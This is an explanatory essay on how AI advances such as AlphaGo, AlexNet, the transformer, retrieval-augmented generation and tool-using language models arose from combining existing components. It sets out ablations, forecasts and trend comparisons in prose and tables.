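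The two networks, by contrast, did not strengthen each other. From a baseline of 1,457 points, the policy network alone added 959 and the value network alone added 620. Together they added 1,433, slightly less than the sum of 1,579, so their benefits were mostly separate but overlapped a little.

The table also suggests that much of AlphaGo was available beforehand. The version with a policy network and rollouts was almost 500 points stronger than Crazy Stone, and it is close to what Maddison and colleagues had built in 2014. The value network, the newer idea, added another 474 points.

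More hardware alone also raised the same program's score by almost 1,000 points, from the level of a strong amateur to that of a professional. In a separate test with two seconds per move, AlphaGo scored 2181 with one graphics processor, 2738 with two, and 3168 with 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors.

The returns diminished quickly, though. Adding a second graphics processor added 557 points, while increasing the number from 176 to 280, along with many more CPUs, added only 28.

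### What people had forecast

AlphaGo is unusually good for studying foresight because several people had predicted when a computer would beat the best Go players. In a 2014 interview Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed that a program would need about ten more years to beat a top player without a handicap, though he said he did not like making predictions. Levy had long said that programs would reach world-champion level around 2035. He had won a 1968 bet that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and had later correctly picked 1997 as the year a program would beat the world chess champion.

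Others expected superhuman Go sooner. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, whose team had built a program that played one form of poker almost perfectly, predicted it within five years. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go and projected superhuman play in about four years. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had predicted a world-champion Go machine within ten years.

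| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Milestone | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | 2007 | World-champion level | By 2017 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Superhuman play | About 2015 |
| Coulom | 2014 | Win without a handicap | About 2024 |
| Bowling | 2015 | Superhuman play | By 2020 |
| Levy | Repeated after 1994 | World-champion level | About 2035 |

Judged against the win over Lee Sedol in March 2016, Yamashita was off by about a year, and Hsu and Bowling were right. So the common claim that experts thought the victory was at least a decade away is true of some well-known experts but not all. Nobody had surveyed the field systematically, so we don't know which view was more common.

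Forecasters could get the date right without predicting the method. Hsu expected the machine to win by brute-force search, as Deep Blue had. Yamashita extended a trend line from past progress and did not name a technique. Yamashita was also somewhat lucky, because progress slowed after 2011 and anyone who had redrawn the line in 2014 would probably have chosen a later date.

Leading experts in tree search could also overlook neural networks. In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues, who included two of the people behind a leading Go program, were confident that computers would eventually match the best humans. They expected this to come from refining Monte Carlo tree search with "a dash of knowledge", and their article doesn't mention neural networks. Five months later, two papers on neural networks for Go appeared. That same month, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, *MIT Technology Review*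 ran a headline that neural networks looked set to beat the best human players.

Levy later explained that he had wrongly assumed programmers would have to get the knowledge out of expert players, who couldn't put it into words. Deep learning made this unnecessary because a network could learn from the moves themselves. He also admitted that he had not allowed for Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, deciding to work on Go.

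Forecasting from past progress means assuming that roughly the same people will keep working on the problem with roughly the same resources. About a year before the victory, game-AI specialists at a meeting generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied forecasts of AI progress, argued soon after the Fan Hui match that the jump was smaller than it looked. Most Go programs came from one or two people or a university group, while AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20, including some of the best specialists in the world. It also used far more hardware than any Go program before it. Some of the difference between the largest version of AlphaGo and Crazy Stone therefore came from staff and hardware rather than the algorithm.

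Brundage also pointed out that other programs were already improving quickly. Darkforest had gained two or three ranks in a few months. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly after its developer added neural networks. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early compared with reported performance, but that a forecaster who had allowed for the extra effort might not have been surprised. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) also concludes that deep learning had not clearly beaten the trend in Go.

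Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, instead saw the result as at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, and as evidence that a new algorithmic idea can cause a sudden jump in ability.

The two sides disagree this much partly because they can measure AlphaGo against different trends. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is roughly one amateur rank, or about 230 Elo points. On a single machine, AlphaGo was 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone, a lead of a little over four ranks, or about four years of progress at the long-run rate. But Zen had reached 5 dan in 2012 and only 6 dan by 2015, and at one rank every three years, the same lead would equal more than twelve years of progress.

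This calculation is rough, because ranks near the top of the scale are closer together than amateur ranks, and counting in professional ranks would make the lead look larger. Either way, AlphaGo was a capability jump. Whether it was also a discontinuity depends on whether the slow years before it were the real trend or a temporary lull. The long-run rate is based on three decades of data and the slow rate on about three years, so four or five years seems the better estimate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that the climb from beginner level to superhuman play took more than thirty years.

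Brundage is right that hardware explains part of the lead, but the ablations show it can't explain most of it. With both networks removed, AlphaGo fell to 1457 points on the same machine, well below Crazy Stone. With both networks and only one graphics processor, it scored 2181, still above Crazy Stone, although the ratings come from separate tournaments with different time limits. The networks and the hardware also depended on each other, because the networks would have been too slow to guide a search without fast processors, and AlphaGo used the graphics processors only to run the networks.

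The effect of effort is harder to isolate. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether computer Go would still have jumped if there had been an economic incentive to work on it earlier. The improvement would probably have been more gradual, with a company funding a program as strong as darkforest a year or two before one as strong as AlphaGo. If so, the jump was large partly because people had invested so little in computer Go before. Anyone trying to anticipate a jump therefore has reason to track where large laboratories are assigning their staff and computers, as well as which techniques they have published.

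After the Lee Sedol match, forecasting Go became much easier. Early in 2017, Brundage gave a 90% probability that no human would defeat AlphaGo that year. He marks this forecast as correct in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) and calls it something of a "freebie" in retrospect. His forecasts as a whole scored only slightly better than chance.

### The same combination in chess

In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which applied a simplified version of the design to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). A single network produced both the move probabilities and the position value. AlphaZero used no rollouts, so λ in the earlier formula was zero. It also used no human games, starting from random play and learning from games against itself. The search improved on the network's choices, and the network then learned to imitate the search.

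In a match of 1,000 chess games reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 against Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program, while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second. The last main idea AlphaZero needed was to train a network, starting from random play, to imitate the program's own search. That idea came from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind had published in October 2017. DeepMind first reported AlphaZero only about two months later, but it had known the idea for longer than that.

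It is harder to establish whether AlphaZero was a jump for chess. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) describes remarkably steady growth in computer chess ratings over several decades, but readers objected that its graph left AlphaZero out. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also shows a smooth trend, but its data come from a rating list of programs that enthusiasts could run on their own computers, so they omit AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released.

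Stockfish adopted a neural network in August 2020 but kept its traditional search, which examines tens of millions of positions a second, and used a small network to score them. Most networks would slow such a search too much, but the design it used, called NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network"), is fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Because a move changes only a few squares, the program keeps the sums in the network's first and largest layer and, after each move, adjusts only the terms for the pieces that moved.

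An earlier attempt to combine tree search with a neural network shows how much the network's speed and quality mattered. In 2015 Matthew Lai built Giraffe, a chess program that used deep learning to evaluate positions. *Performance Trends in AI* gives its rating as 2412, about the level of chess programs from the late 1990s. Anyone who judged this combination by Giraffe would have concluded that neural networks had little to offer chess.

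In the Stockfish developers' tests, NNUE added roughly 90 Elo points. Grace estimates that chess programs had gained around 50 points a year over four decades, so this was nearly two years of progress. The gain was far smaller than AlphaGo's in Go, perhaps because Stockfish already had a good way to score positions and earlier Go programs did not.

The delay depends on what counts as the last component. Yu Nasu published NNUE for shogi programs in 2018, and Stockfish's developers brought it to chess about two years later. The delay was closer to thirty years if measured from the first neural networks that could score game positions, but for most of that time nobody had a network that was both accurate and fast enough for a chess search.

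## Image recognition in 2012 and the transformer in 2017

Go programmers turned to large neural networks after AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, won a 2012 image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017, a team at Google introduced the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Almost every part of both systems already existed. AlexNet combined them at a larger scale, and the transformer's main advance was to remove recurrence, the method of processing text one word at a time.

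### The parts of AlexNet

AlexNet is a *convolutional network*, a kind of neural network that slides small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector uses the same parameters at every position, so one that has learned to find vertical edges can find them anywhere in the image. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which has 60 million parameters.

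Training a network that large took several other ingredients. Graphics processors, the chips that draw images in video games, perform many simple calculations at once. *Rectified units* replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, which speeds up training. *Dropout* switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so the network can't memorise its examples by relying on a few units. The examples came from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled images. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the annual ImageNet contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories.

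| Component | Earliest version | Version close to AlexNet's |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified units | 1969 | 2010 |
| Convolutional networks | 1979 | 1989 |
| Dropout | 1990 (a related method) | 2012 |
| Graphics processors for neural networks | 2004 | 2011 |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 2010 (first contest) |

Most of the early dates come from *2011* (Schmidhuber, 2021). Jürgen Schmidhuber led the laboratory behind a rival network and has an interest in showing that AlexNet's parts were old. Graphics processors were also inconvenient for other calculations until 2007, because programmers had to express them as graphics operations (*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, 2010).

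Dropout was the last component to arrive. Hinton's group published it in July 2012, about three months before the contest results, but it isn't clear that AlexNet needed it. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that their network overfitted substantially without dropout, while Schmidhuber argues that a network could win vision contests without it. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher who had doubted neural networks, wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2017 that dropout was "not so crucial any more", but newer techniques had partly replaced it by then, so his remark is weak evidence about 2012. If dropout was essential, the delay was a few months. Otherwise the last essential component was ImageNet, and the delay was three years.

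### A ten-point lead

Programs in the contest made five guesses about each image, and an image counted as an error if all five were wrong. The organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives the results up to 2013, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives the later ones.

| Year | Winner | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
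| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% |

The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. A trained human misclassifies about 5% of the images.

Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several of their design choices separately. Removing any one of the middle layers raised the error on the first guess by about 2 percentage points. Normalising the outputs of neighbouring units lowered the five-guess error by 1.2 points, and averaging five networks instead of using one lowered it by 1.8. In a test on small images, a network with rectified units reached a set training error six times as fast as one with older units. No single refinement explains much of the ten-point lead. The tests did not cover the large dataset or the graphics processors, to which Malik gives a lot of the credit.

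AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* nonetheless puts AlexNet only a few years ahead of the trend. The winning error had fallen by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011. At that rate, AlexNet's further 9.4-point drop would have taken almost four years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead. AI Impacts also tried two other curves, because cutting error from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%, and these put the lead at four or six years.

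All three estimates depend on the change between two contests. Without AlexNet, the lowest error in 2012 would still have been 25.8%, so the older methods had improved by only 1.2 points a year since 2010. At that rate, AlexNet was almost eight years ahead. It was a capability jump on any of these estimates, but the record is too short to determine how large.

The ImageNet trend also left out earlier progress in deep networks, because nobody entered one in the competition in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). Researchers had been training convolutional networks on graphics processors since 2006, as *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* recounts. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and others in Schmidhuber's laboratory built a much faster version, later known as DanNet.

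By September 2012 DanNet had won four contests, on Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation and signs of cancer in tissue samples. On traffic signs, its error rate was 0.56%, compared with 1.16% for people and 1.69% for the closest rival program, also a neural network. It had won the qualifying round a few months earlier only narrowly, with an error rate of 1.02% against 1.03% for the runner-up, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014).

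DanNet shows that convolutional networks and graphics processors already worked well together. AlexNet extended the combination to a much larger set of photographs, and this persuaded other researchers. Malik recalls telling Hinton that computer-vision researchers would need to see results on the real-world datasets they used. In 2013, 24 teams entered the ImageNet contest, more than in the previous three years combined, and most of them used convolutional networks. The 2012 result would have looked like a sudden jump to somebody who followed only ImageNet, but the method was already winning smaller contests.

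### How attention works

Before 2017, most leading translation programs used *recurrent networks*, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. The most common kind was the *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM (1997), which has extra controls over what stays in the summary. Long sentences still overloaded the summary, so in 2014 researchers added *attention*, which lets a network look back at every word and give each one a weight.

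For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one word's query by another word's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a score for how relevant the second word is to the first. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write the whole calculation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

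In an example with invented numbers and d = 4, the phrase "river bank" has the query (1, 1, 1, 1) for "bank" and the keys (2, 1, 1, 0) for "river" and (1, 0, 1, 0) for "bank".

| Word | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 4 | 2 | 0.73 | (10, 0) |
| bank | 2 | 1 | 0.27 | (0, 10) |

The new representation of "bank" is 0.73 × (10, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 10) = (7.3, 2.7). It contains a lot of information from "river", which helps later layers distinguish a riverbank from a bank that lends money. Without the division by √d, the weights would have been 0.88 and 0.12. Longer keys tend to produce larger scores, so without the division nearly all the weight would go to one word. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this would slow training.

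### An advance by removal

Besides attention, the transformer uses two techniques that "Attention Is All You Need" cites as earlier work. *Residual connections*, from 2015, add a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. *Layer normalization*, from 2016, rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard range. If layer normalization was the last component to appear, the transformer followed it by about a year.

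The decisive step was to replace recurrent networks with *self-attention*, which compares the words of a sequence with each other. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the eight authors, proposed the change. A recurrent network can't process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, so much of a graphics processor sits idle. A transformer can process all the words of a training sentence at once. However, the computation needed for self-attention grows with the square of the text's length, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). A text of 100 words has 10,000 pairs to compare, counting both directions and each word with itself, and one of 1,000 words has a million.

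On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the larger transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. The best earlier result was 26.4, from several networks combined. The smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about 4% of the training compute those networks used.

Whether removing a part counts as combining is debatable. In the patent counts by Youn and colleagues, an invention with codes A, B and C would be a new combination even if an earlier one had A, B, C and D. But someone looking for techniques that had never been combined would have missed the transformer, because translation programs already used attention and residual connections together.

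Testing removals would not have been enough either, because recurrence also encoded word order, and deleting it without a replacement would have made translations worse. Vaswani and colleagues had to add a signal for each word's position, and they ran eight attention calculations side by side in each layer. The transformer's main novelty was therefore a removal plus some new components, which makes it a borderline combination at best. It supports the idea that most parts of a breakthrough are public beforehand, but it is much weaker evidence that joining two techniques tends to succeed.

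### Where the efficiency gains came from

By one estimate, better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They measured each one's *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement without it. A technique that reaches the same result with a third of the compute has a gain of 3×.

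They started with ablations on a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. In each test they replaced one component with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each attention step, not after | 1.87× |
| A newer rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW) | 1.67× |
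| Rotary position signals | 1.44× |
| A newer nonlinear function (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| A simpler form of normalization (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

The gains are small partly because these changes refine a design that already worked. Some of them mainly make training more stable, which this measure misses. Their effects also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes together, the gain was 1.33×, compared with the 3.55× predicted by multiplying the separate results. They compare reversing a change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than in a Model T. One-at-a-time ablations can therefore overstate how much new parts improve on old ones.

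Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. After subtracting the error that no model can avoid, they found that a transformer's error fell in proportion to compute^−0.093 and an LSTM's in proportion to compute^−0.067. Undoing four of the later refinements changed the transformer's exponent only slightly, to −0.089. With the original exponents, an LSTM needs about 600 times more compute to match the improvement that a transformer gets from 100 times more, so the transformer's advantage grows about sixfold with every hundredfold increase in its compute.

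The other large gain came from rebalancing model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With 100 times the compute, a developer would use about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about ten each. This rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, changed the ratio of parameters to text and did not combine existing techniques.

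| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The transformer and the rebalancing together account for 88% of the total. "Everything else" includes a 2× gain, estimated in the literature, from *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each word.

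The 88% is uncertain, partly because the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ operations and the table extrapolates to 1.3 × 10²². If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, though the two large changes would still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning LSTMs than transformers for large scale, so a better LSTM might narrow the gap. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000×. Better datasets, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, may explain part of the difference.

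### Why the transformer could look modest

The transformer's advantage was much lower in small experiments. At the error level that Gundlach and colleagues used for their ablations, all the tested changes together, including the transformer, gave a gain of only 7.9×. Extending their curves to smaller scales suggests that an LSTM would outperform the transformer below roughly 10¹³ operations, although that is far outside the range they tested.

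The translation results of 2017 didn't show the growing advantage either. The best score by a single model had already risen from 24.6 to 26.0 since 2016, so another 2.4 points could look like a good year's progress. To recognise this kind of advance early, researchers have to train both the old and the new design at several sizes and compare how quickly each improves with size. That is expensive, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute would make such advances harder to discover as well as to use.

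This also complicates estimates of the hit rate. A new method may look like a failure or a minor improvement in a small test even if it would produce a jump with a thousand times more compute. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but shows no yearly progress relative to ordinary transformers because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

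### Were the datasets more important?

Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* attributes these advances to data. In this account, the underlying methods existed by the 1990s, and each breakthrough came when researchers first used a new source of data at scale. AlexNet used ImageNet, and transformers used the web. If nobody had invented either design, another might have worked instead. As evidence, the essay describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it roughly matched a transformer trained on the same data.

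The 2012 contest doesn't fit a strong version of this view. All the teams could train on the same images, and the runner-up's error was still almost ten points higher than AlexNet's. Training AlexNet on additional ImageNet pictures lowered its error by only about one more point, to 15.3%. A large dataset was probably necessary, since earlier ones were too small for deep networks, but it helped far more when combined with such a network. The transformer likewise beat its predecessors on standard translation data.

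The argument about replacements is stronger. Given DanNet, somebody else would probably soon have won ImageNet with a similar network. LSTMs are a less convincing substitute for transformers because, on the estimates above, they would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to learn equally well from the web. Another design might have replaced transformers, but the alternative in the essay came after people had seen what transformers could do.

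A better test varies the data and the method separately. Patel and Han did this in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), training models with different years' methods on different years' public datasets. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because prediction errors on different datasets aren't comparable. Their conclusion, stated in the title, seriously challenges accounts that credit mainly algorithms. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of the 2023 budget in the table above, so a method whose advantage grows with scale would have shown only part of that advantage.

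Anyone watching for the next combination should therefore count datasets as components. ImageNet had been public for three years when AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and networks that could use the dataset were already winning smaller contests.

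## Language models joined with document retrieval and outside tools

A language model can use a collection of documents after training, by looking up relevant text whenever someone asks a question, whereas AlexNet needed ImageNet only for training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave this method its usual name, *retrieval-augmented generation* or RAG. A plain language model stores facts only in its parameters, so engineers can't easily correct an outdated fact or trace where an answer came from, and the model sometimes makes facts up.

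### From a question to an answer

Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, combined a search component called a *retriever* with BART, a language model with 400 million parameters.

1. Before any questions arrive, a program splits Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network turns each passage into a *vector*, a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.
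2. A second network turns the question into a vector of the same length.
3. The retriever scores a passage by multiplying its vector by the question's vector, entry by entry, and adding up the results. It keeps the five or ten passages with the highest scores, using an index that finds them without checking all 21 million.
4. BART reads the question together with each of these passages in turn and gives a probability for every possible answer. The system then averages over the passages, with more weight on those that scored higher.

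As a formula, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_(i−1))

The sum runs over the retrieved passages z, and the passage weights p(z | x) come from applying softmax to the scores. The product runs over the word fragments of the answer, and each factor is the probability BART assigns to the next fragment given the question, the passage and the answer so far.

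Suppose the question is "Which currency do people need in Scotland?", its vector is (1, 2), and the retriever keeps two passages. These numbers are invented.

| Passage | Vector | Score | Weight | "pound" | then "sterling" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on Scotland's currency | (2, 1.5) | 5 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| B, on Scottish banks | (0.5, 1.5) | 3.5 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

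The probability of "pound sterling" is 0.82 × 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.20, or about 0.63.

The formula also explains how the retriever can learn. Passage A makes the right answer much more likely than passage B does, so moving weight from B to A raises the total. Training therefore shifts the question's vector towards passages like A, although nobody has labelled A as the useful one. (The retriever did have a head start, because its developers had already trained it on questions with labelled passages.)

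A variant of the system averages over the passages for each fragment instead of once per answer. In the example this gives 0.83 × 0.73, or about 0.60. The variant is useful when an answer, such as a sentence that names two of Hemingway's novels, draws on several passages.

### Old parts and a three-point gain

None of the parts was new. BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query, dates from the 1990s. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had already combined machine learning with an external store of knowledge. In 2017, DrQA answered questions by finding Wikipedia articles and using a neural network to extract the answer. By 2019, researchers were using pretrained language models to turn passages into vectors.

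*REALM* (2020) came three months before the RAG paper (Lewis et al.) and also retrieved text before making a prediction. It trained its retriever and language model together, but it answered questions only with text copied word for word from a passage. The RAG paper used a newer retriever, DPR, and let a language model write the answer freely.

They tested the system on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google, and counted the answers that matched exactly.

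| System | Retrieval | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | No | 34.5% |
| T5 with extra training on facts | No | 36.6% |
| REALM | Yes | 40.4% |
| DPR | Yes | 41.5% |
| RAG | Yes | 44.5% |

RAG beat a language model about 27 times the size of BART by eight to ten points, and no larger model available at the time could match it without retrieval. But it led DPR, which was a month old, by only three points. RAG was a large improvement over plain language models, but among retrieval systems it continued a pattern of quick, steady progress.

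The ablations show that good vectors mattered most for answering questions. On a separate set of development questions, the full system scored 44.0%. It scored 41.2% with the retriever frozen during training and only 31.8% with BM25 keyword search, which was lower than T5's score without any retrieval. But on a fact-checking test, keyword search did slightly better than vectors, perhaps because the claims were full of names.

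BART's own knowledge contributed too. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system was still right 11.8% of the time.

Lewis and colleagues also found that replacing the documents updated the system's knowledge without further training. They listed 82 offices, such as the presidency of Peru, that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 office-holders when using the 2016 edition of Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 office-holders when using the 2018 edition. When the edition and the year didn't match, it named at most 12% correctly.

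### RETRO and the value of a larger library

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's RETRO, which uses a library of about 1.75 trillion word fragments, hundreds of times the size of Wikipedia. RETRO retrieves continually rather than once per question. It divides its text into chunks of 64 fragments and, after each chunk, finds similar chunks in the library. It then feeds these, along with the text that followed them in the original documents, into the layers that predict the next chunk.

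Borgeaud and colleagues trained models with and without retrieval at several sizes, from about 150 million to 7 billion parameters. At every size, retrieval improved predictions about as much as making the model ten times larger. RETRO, their model with retrieval, is better known for performing comparably at 7.5 billion parameters to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, which were about 25 times its size. The tenfold figure is the better estimate of what retrieval added because it comes from comparing models with the same design and training text, whereas GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 came from other laboratories.

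Part of RETRO's gain on some tests came from copying, because its library contained passages that overlapped with the test articles. On one set of Wikipedia articles, the model without retrieval had a *perplexity* of 22.96, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing each fragment of text from 23 equally likely options. Retrieval from Wikipedia lowered this to 18.97, and retrieval from the whole library lowered it to 3.92, which is too large a drop to come from better prediction alone. But retrieval also helped at every model size on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the library was complete, so copying explains only part of the improvement.

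Retrieval made no difference on mathematics problems or chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, where the retrieved text was probably not useful. It also helped less with question answering than RETRO's size might suggest. On Natural Questions, RETRO scored 45.5%, compared with 30.4% for the same kind of model without retrieval. This was only one point above RAG, which used a much smaller language model.

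Developers could get most of these benefits without training a new model from scratch. Borgeaud and colleagues froze an existing model, added the retrieval layers and trained only those, using 3% as much text as the original training. The result performed nearly as well as a RETRO model trained from scratch. Retrieval therefore takes unusually little training to add, so a model's abilities may change within a few weeks of its release.

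### How a model uses a tool

A model calls a tool by writing a request into its text. For example, it might be writing a sentence about a study in which 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test. Before stating the percentage, the model writes `Calculator(400 / 1400)` followed by an arrow. The scaffold detects the arrow, pauses the model, runs the calculation and inserts the result, 0.29. The model then continues, and can easily predict "29%" because the text now contains the correct number.

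A language model can use any program as a tool if the program's input and output can be written as text. The hard part is getting the model to make a useful request at the right moment. Researchers tried to do this with examples from people, prompts and automatically generated training data.

### WebGPT

OpenAI's WebGPT gave GPT-3 a web browser. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) state in *WebGPT* that they focused on combining search and text generation rather than trying to improve either one. At each step, the model received a written summary of the question and the current page, and replied with a command to, for example, search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

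GPT-3 couldn't use these commands at first, so OpenAI trained it on about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and OpenAI used these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and submitted the one this second model ranked highest.

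WebGPT answered questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. An earlier retrieval system's answers were preferred to the Reddit answers 23% of the time, though that system used far less compute.

It is unclear how much the browser contributed, because Nakano and colleagues did not test a version without it on these questions. Choosing the best of 64 answers helped, since people preferred the result to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. The closest thing to a comparison with and without the browser is a test of common misconceptions, where every version of WebGPT gave more true answers than plain GPT-3 of any size. But WebGPT also had the human examples and extra attempts on that test, so it does not isolate the browser's effect.

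### Letting a program do the arithmetic

Language models of the time often worked out which calculations a problem required but got the arithmetic wrong. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) instead had the model write a short Python program, which an ordinary Python interpreter then ran. If Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the program multiplies 5 by 3 and subtracts the result from 23.

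"PAL: Program-aided Language Models" used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to compare several methods on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math word problems. It also made a harder version of the benchmark by replacing one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits.

| Method, all with Codex | GSM8K | Larger numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 19.7% | 5.0% |
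| Written reasoning | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Python program, no interpreter | 23.2% | not tested |
| Python program and interpreter | 72.0% | 61.2% |

The interpreter added 6.4 points over written reasoning, which scored 65.6%. The gap shrank to 2.4 points when the model made 40 attempts and submitted its most common answer, scoring 80.4% with the interpreter and 78.0% with written reasoning. Removing the interpreter and having the model work out the result of the Python code itself lowered the score by 49 points, but that figure overstates the tool's contribution, because anyone without an interpreter would use written reasoning instead.

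With larger numbers, the tool raised the score by 38 points. Gao and colleagues examined 25 of the failures and found that in 16 of them the written reasoning was almost the same as for the easier version, so the main problem was arithmetic. The same combination could therefore look like a small or a large improvement, depending on whether the benchmark contained hard arithmetic.

### Toolformer

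Examples written by people are expensive, so Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a language model write its own examples of tool requests in *Toolformer*. They gave the model a few samples of each kind of request and asked it to insert similar ones into ordinary web text. They then ran all the requests and kept only those whose results made the following text easier to predict.

To decide which requests to keep, the researchers measured the model's prediction error with the request and its result, with only the request, and with neither. A request passed if including it with its result lowered the error by more than a set amount compared with the better of the other two. A request for the length of the Nile, placed just before the text stated that length, lowered the error by 2.08. A request to divide 85 patients by 23, where the 23 was actually a percentage, raised the error slightly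 and was discarded. The researchers then trained the model further on the text with the requests that passed included.

The tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. The model was GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy on three sets of word problems.

| Model | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.5% | 5.2% | 9.9% |
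| Toolformer, tools off | 14.8% | 6.3% | 15.0% |
| Toolformer, tools on | 40.4% | 29.4% | 44.0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 14.0% | 10.0% | 19.8% |

With a calculator, Toolformer clearly beat GPT-3, a model about 26 times its size, on math problems. Wikipedia search improved its answers to general-knowledge questions, but it still scored lower than GPT-3 on a trivia benchmark, 48.8% to 65.9%.

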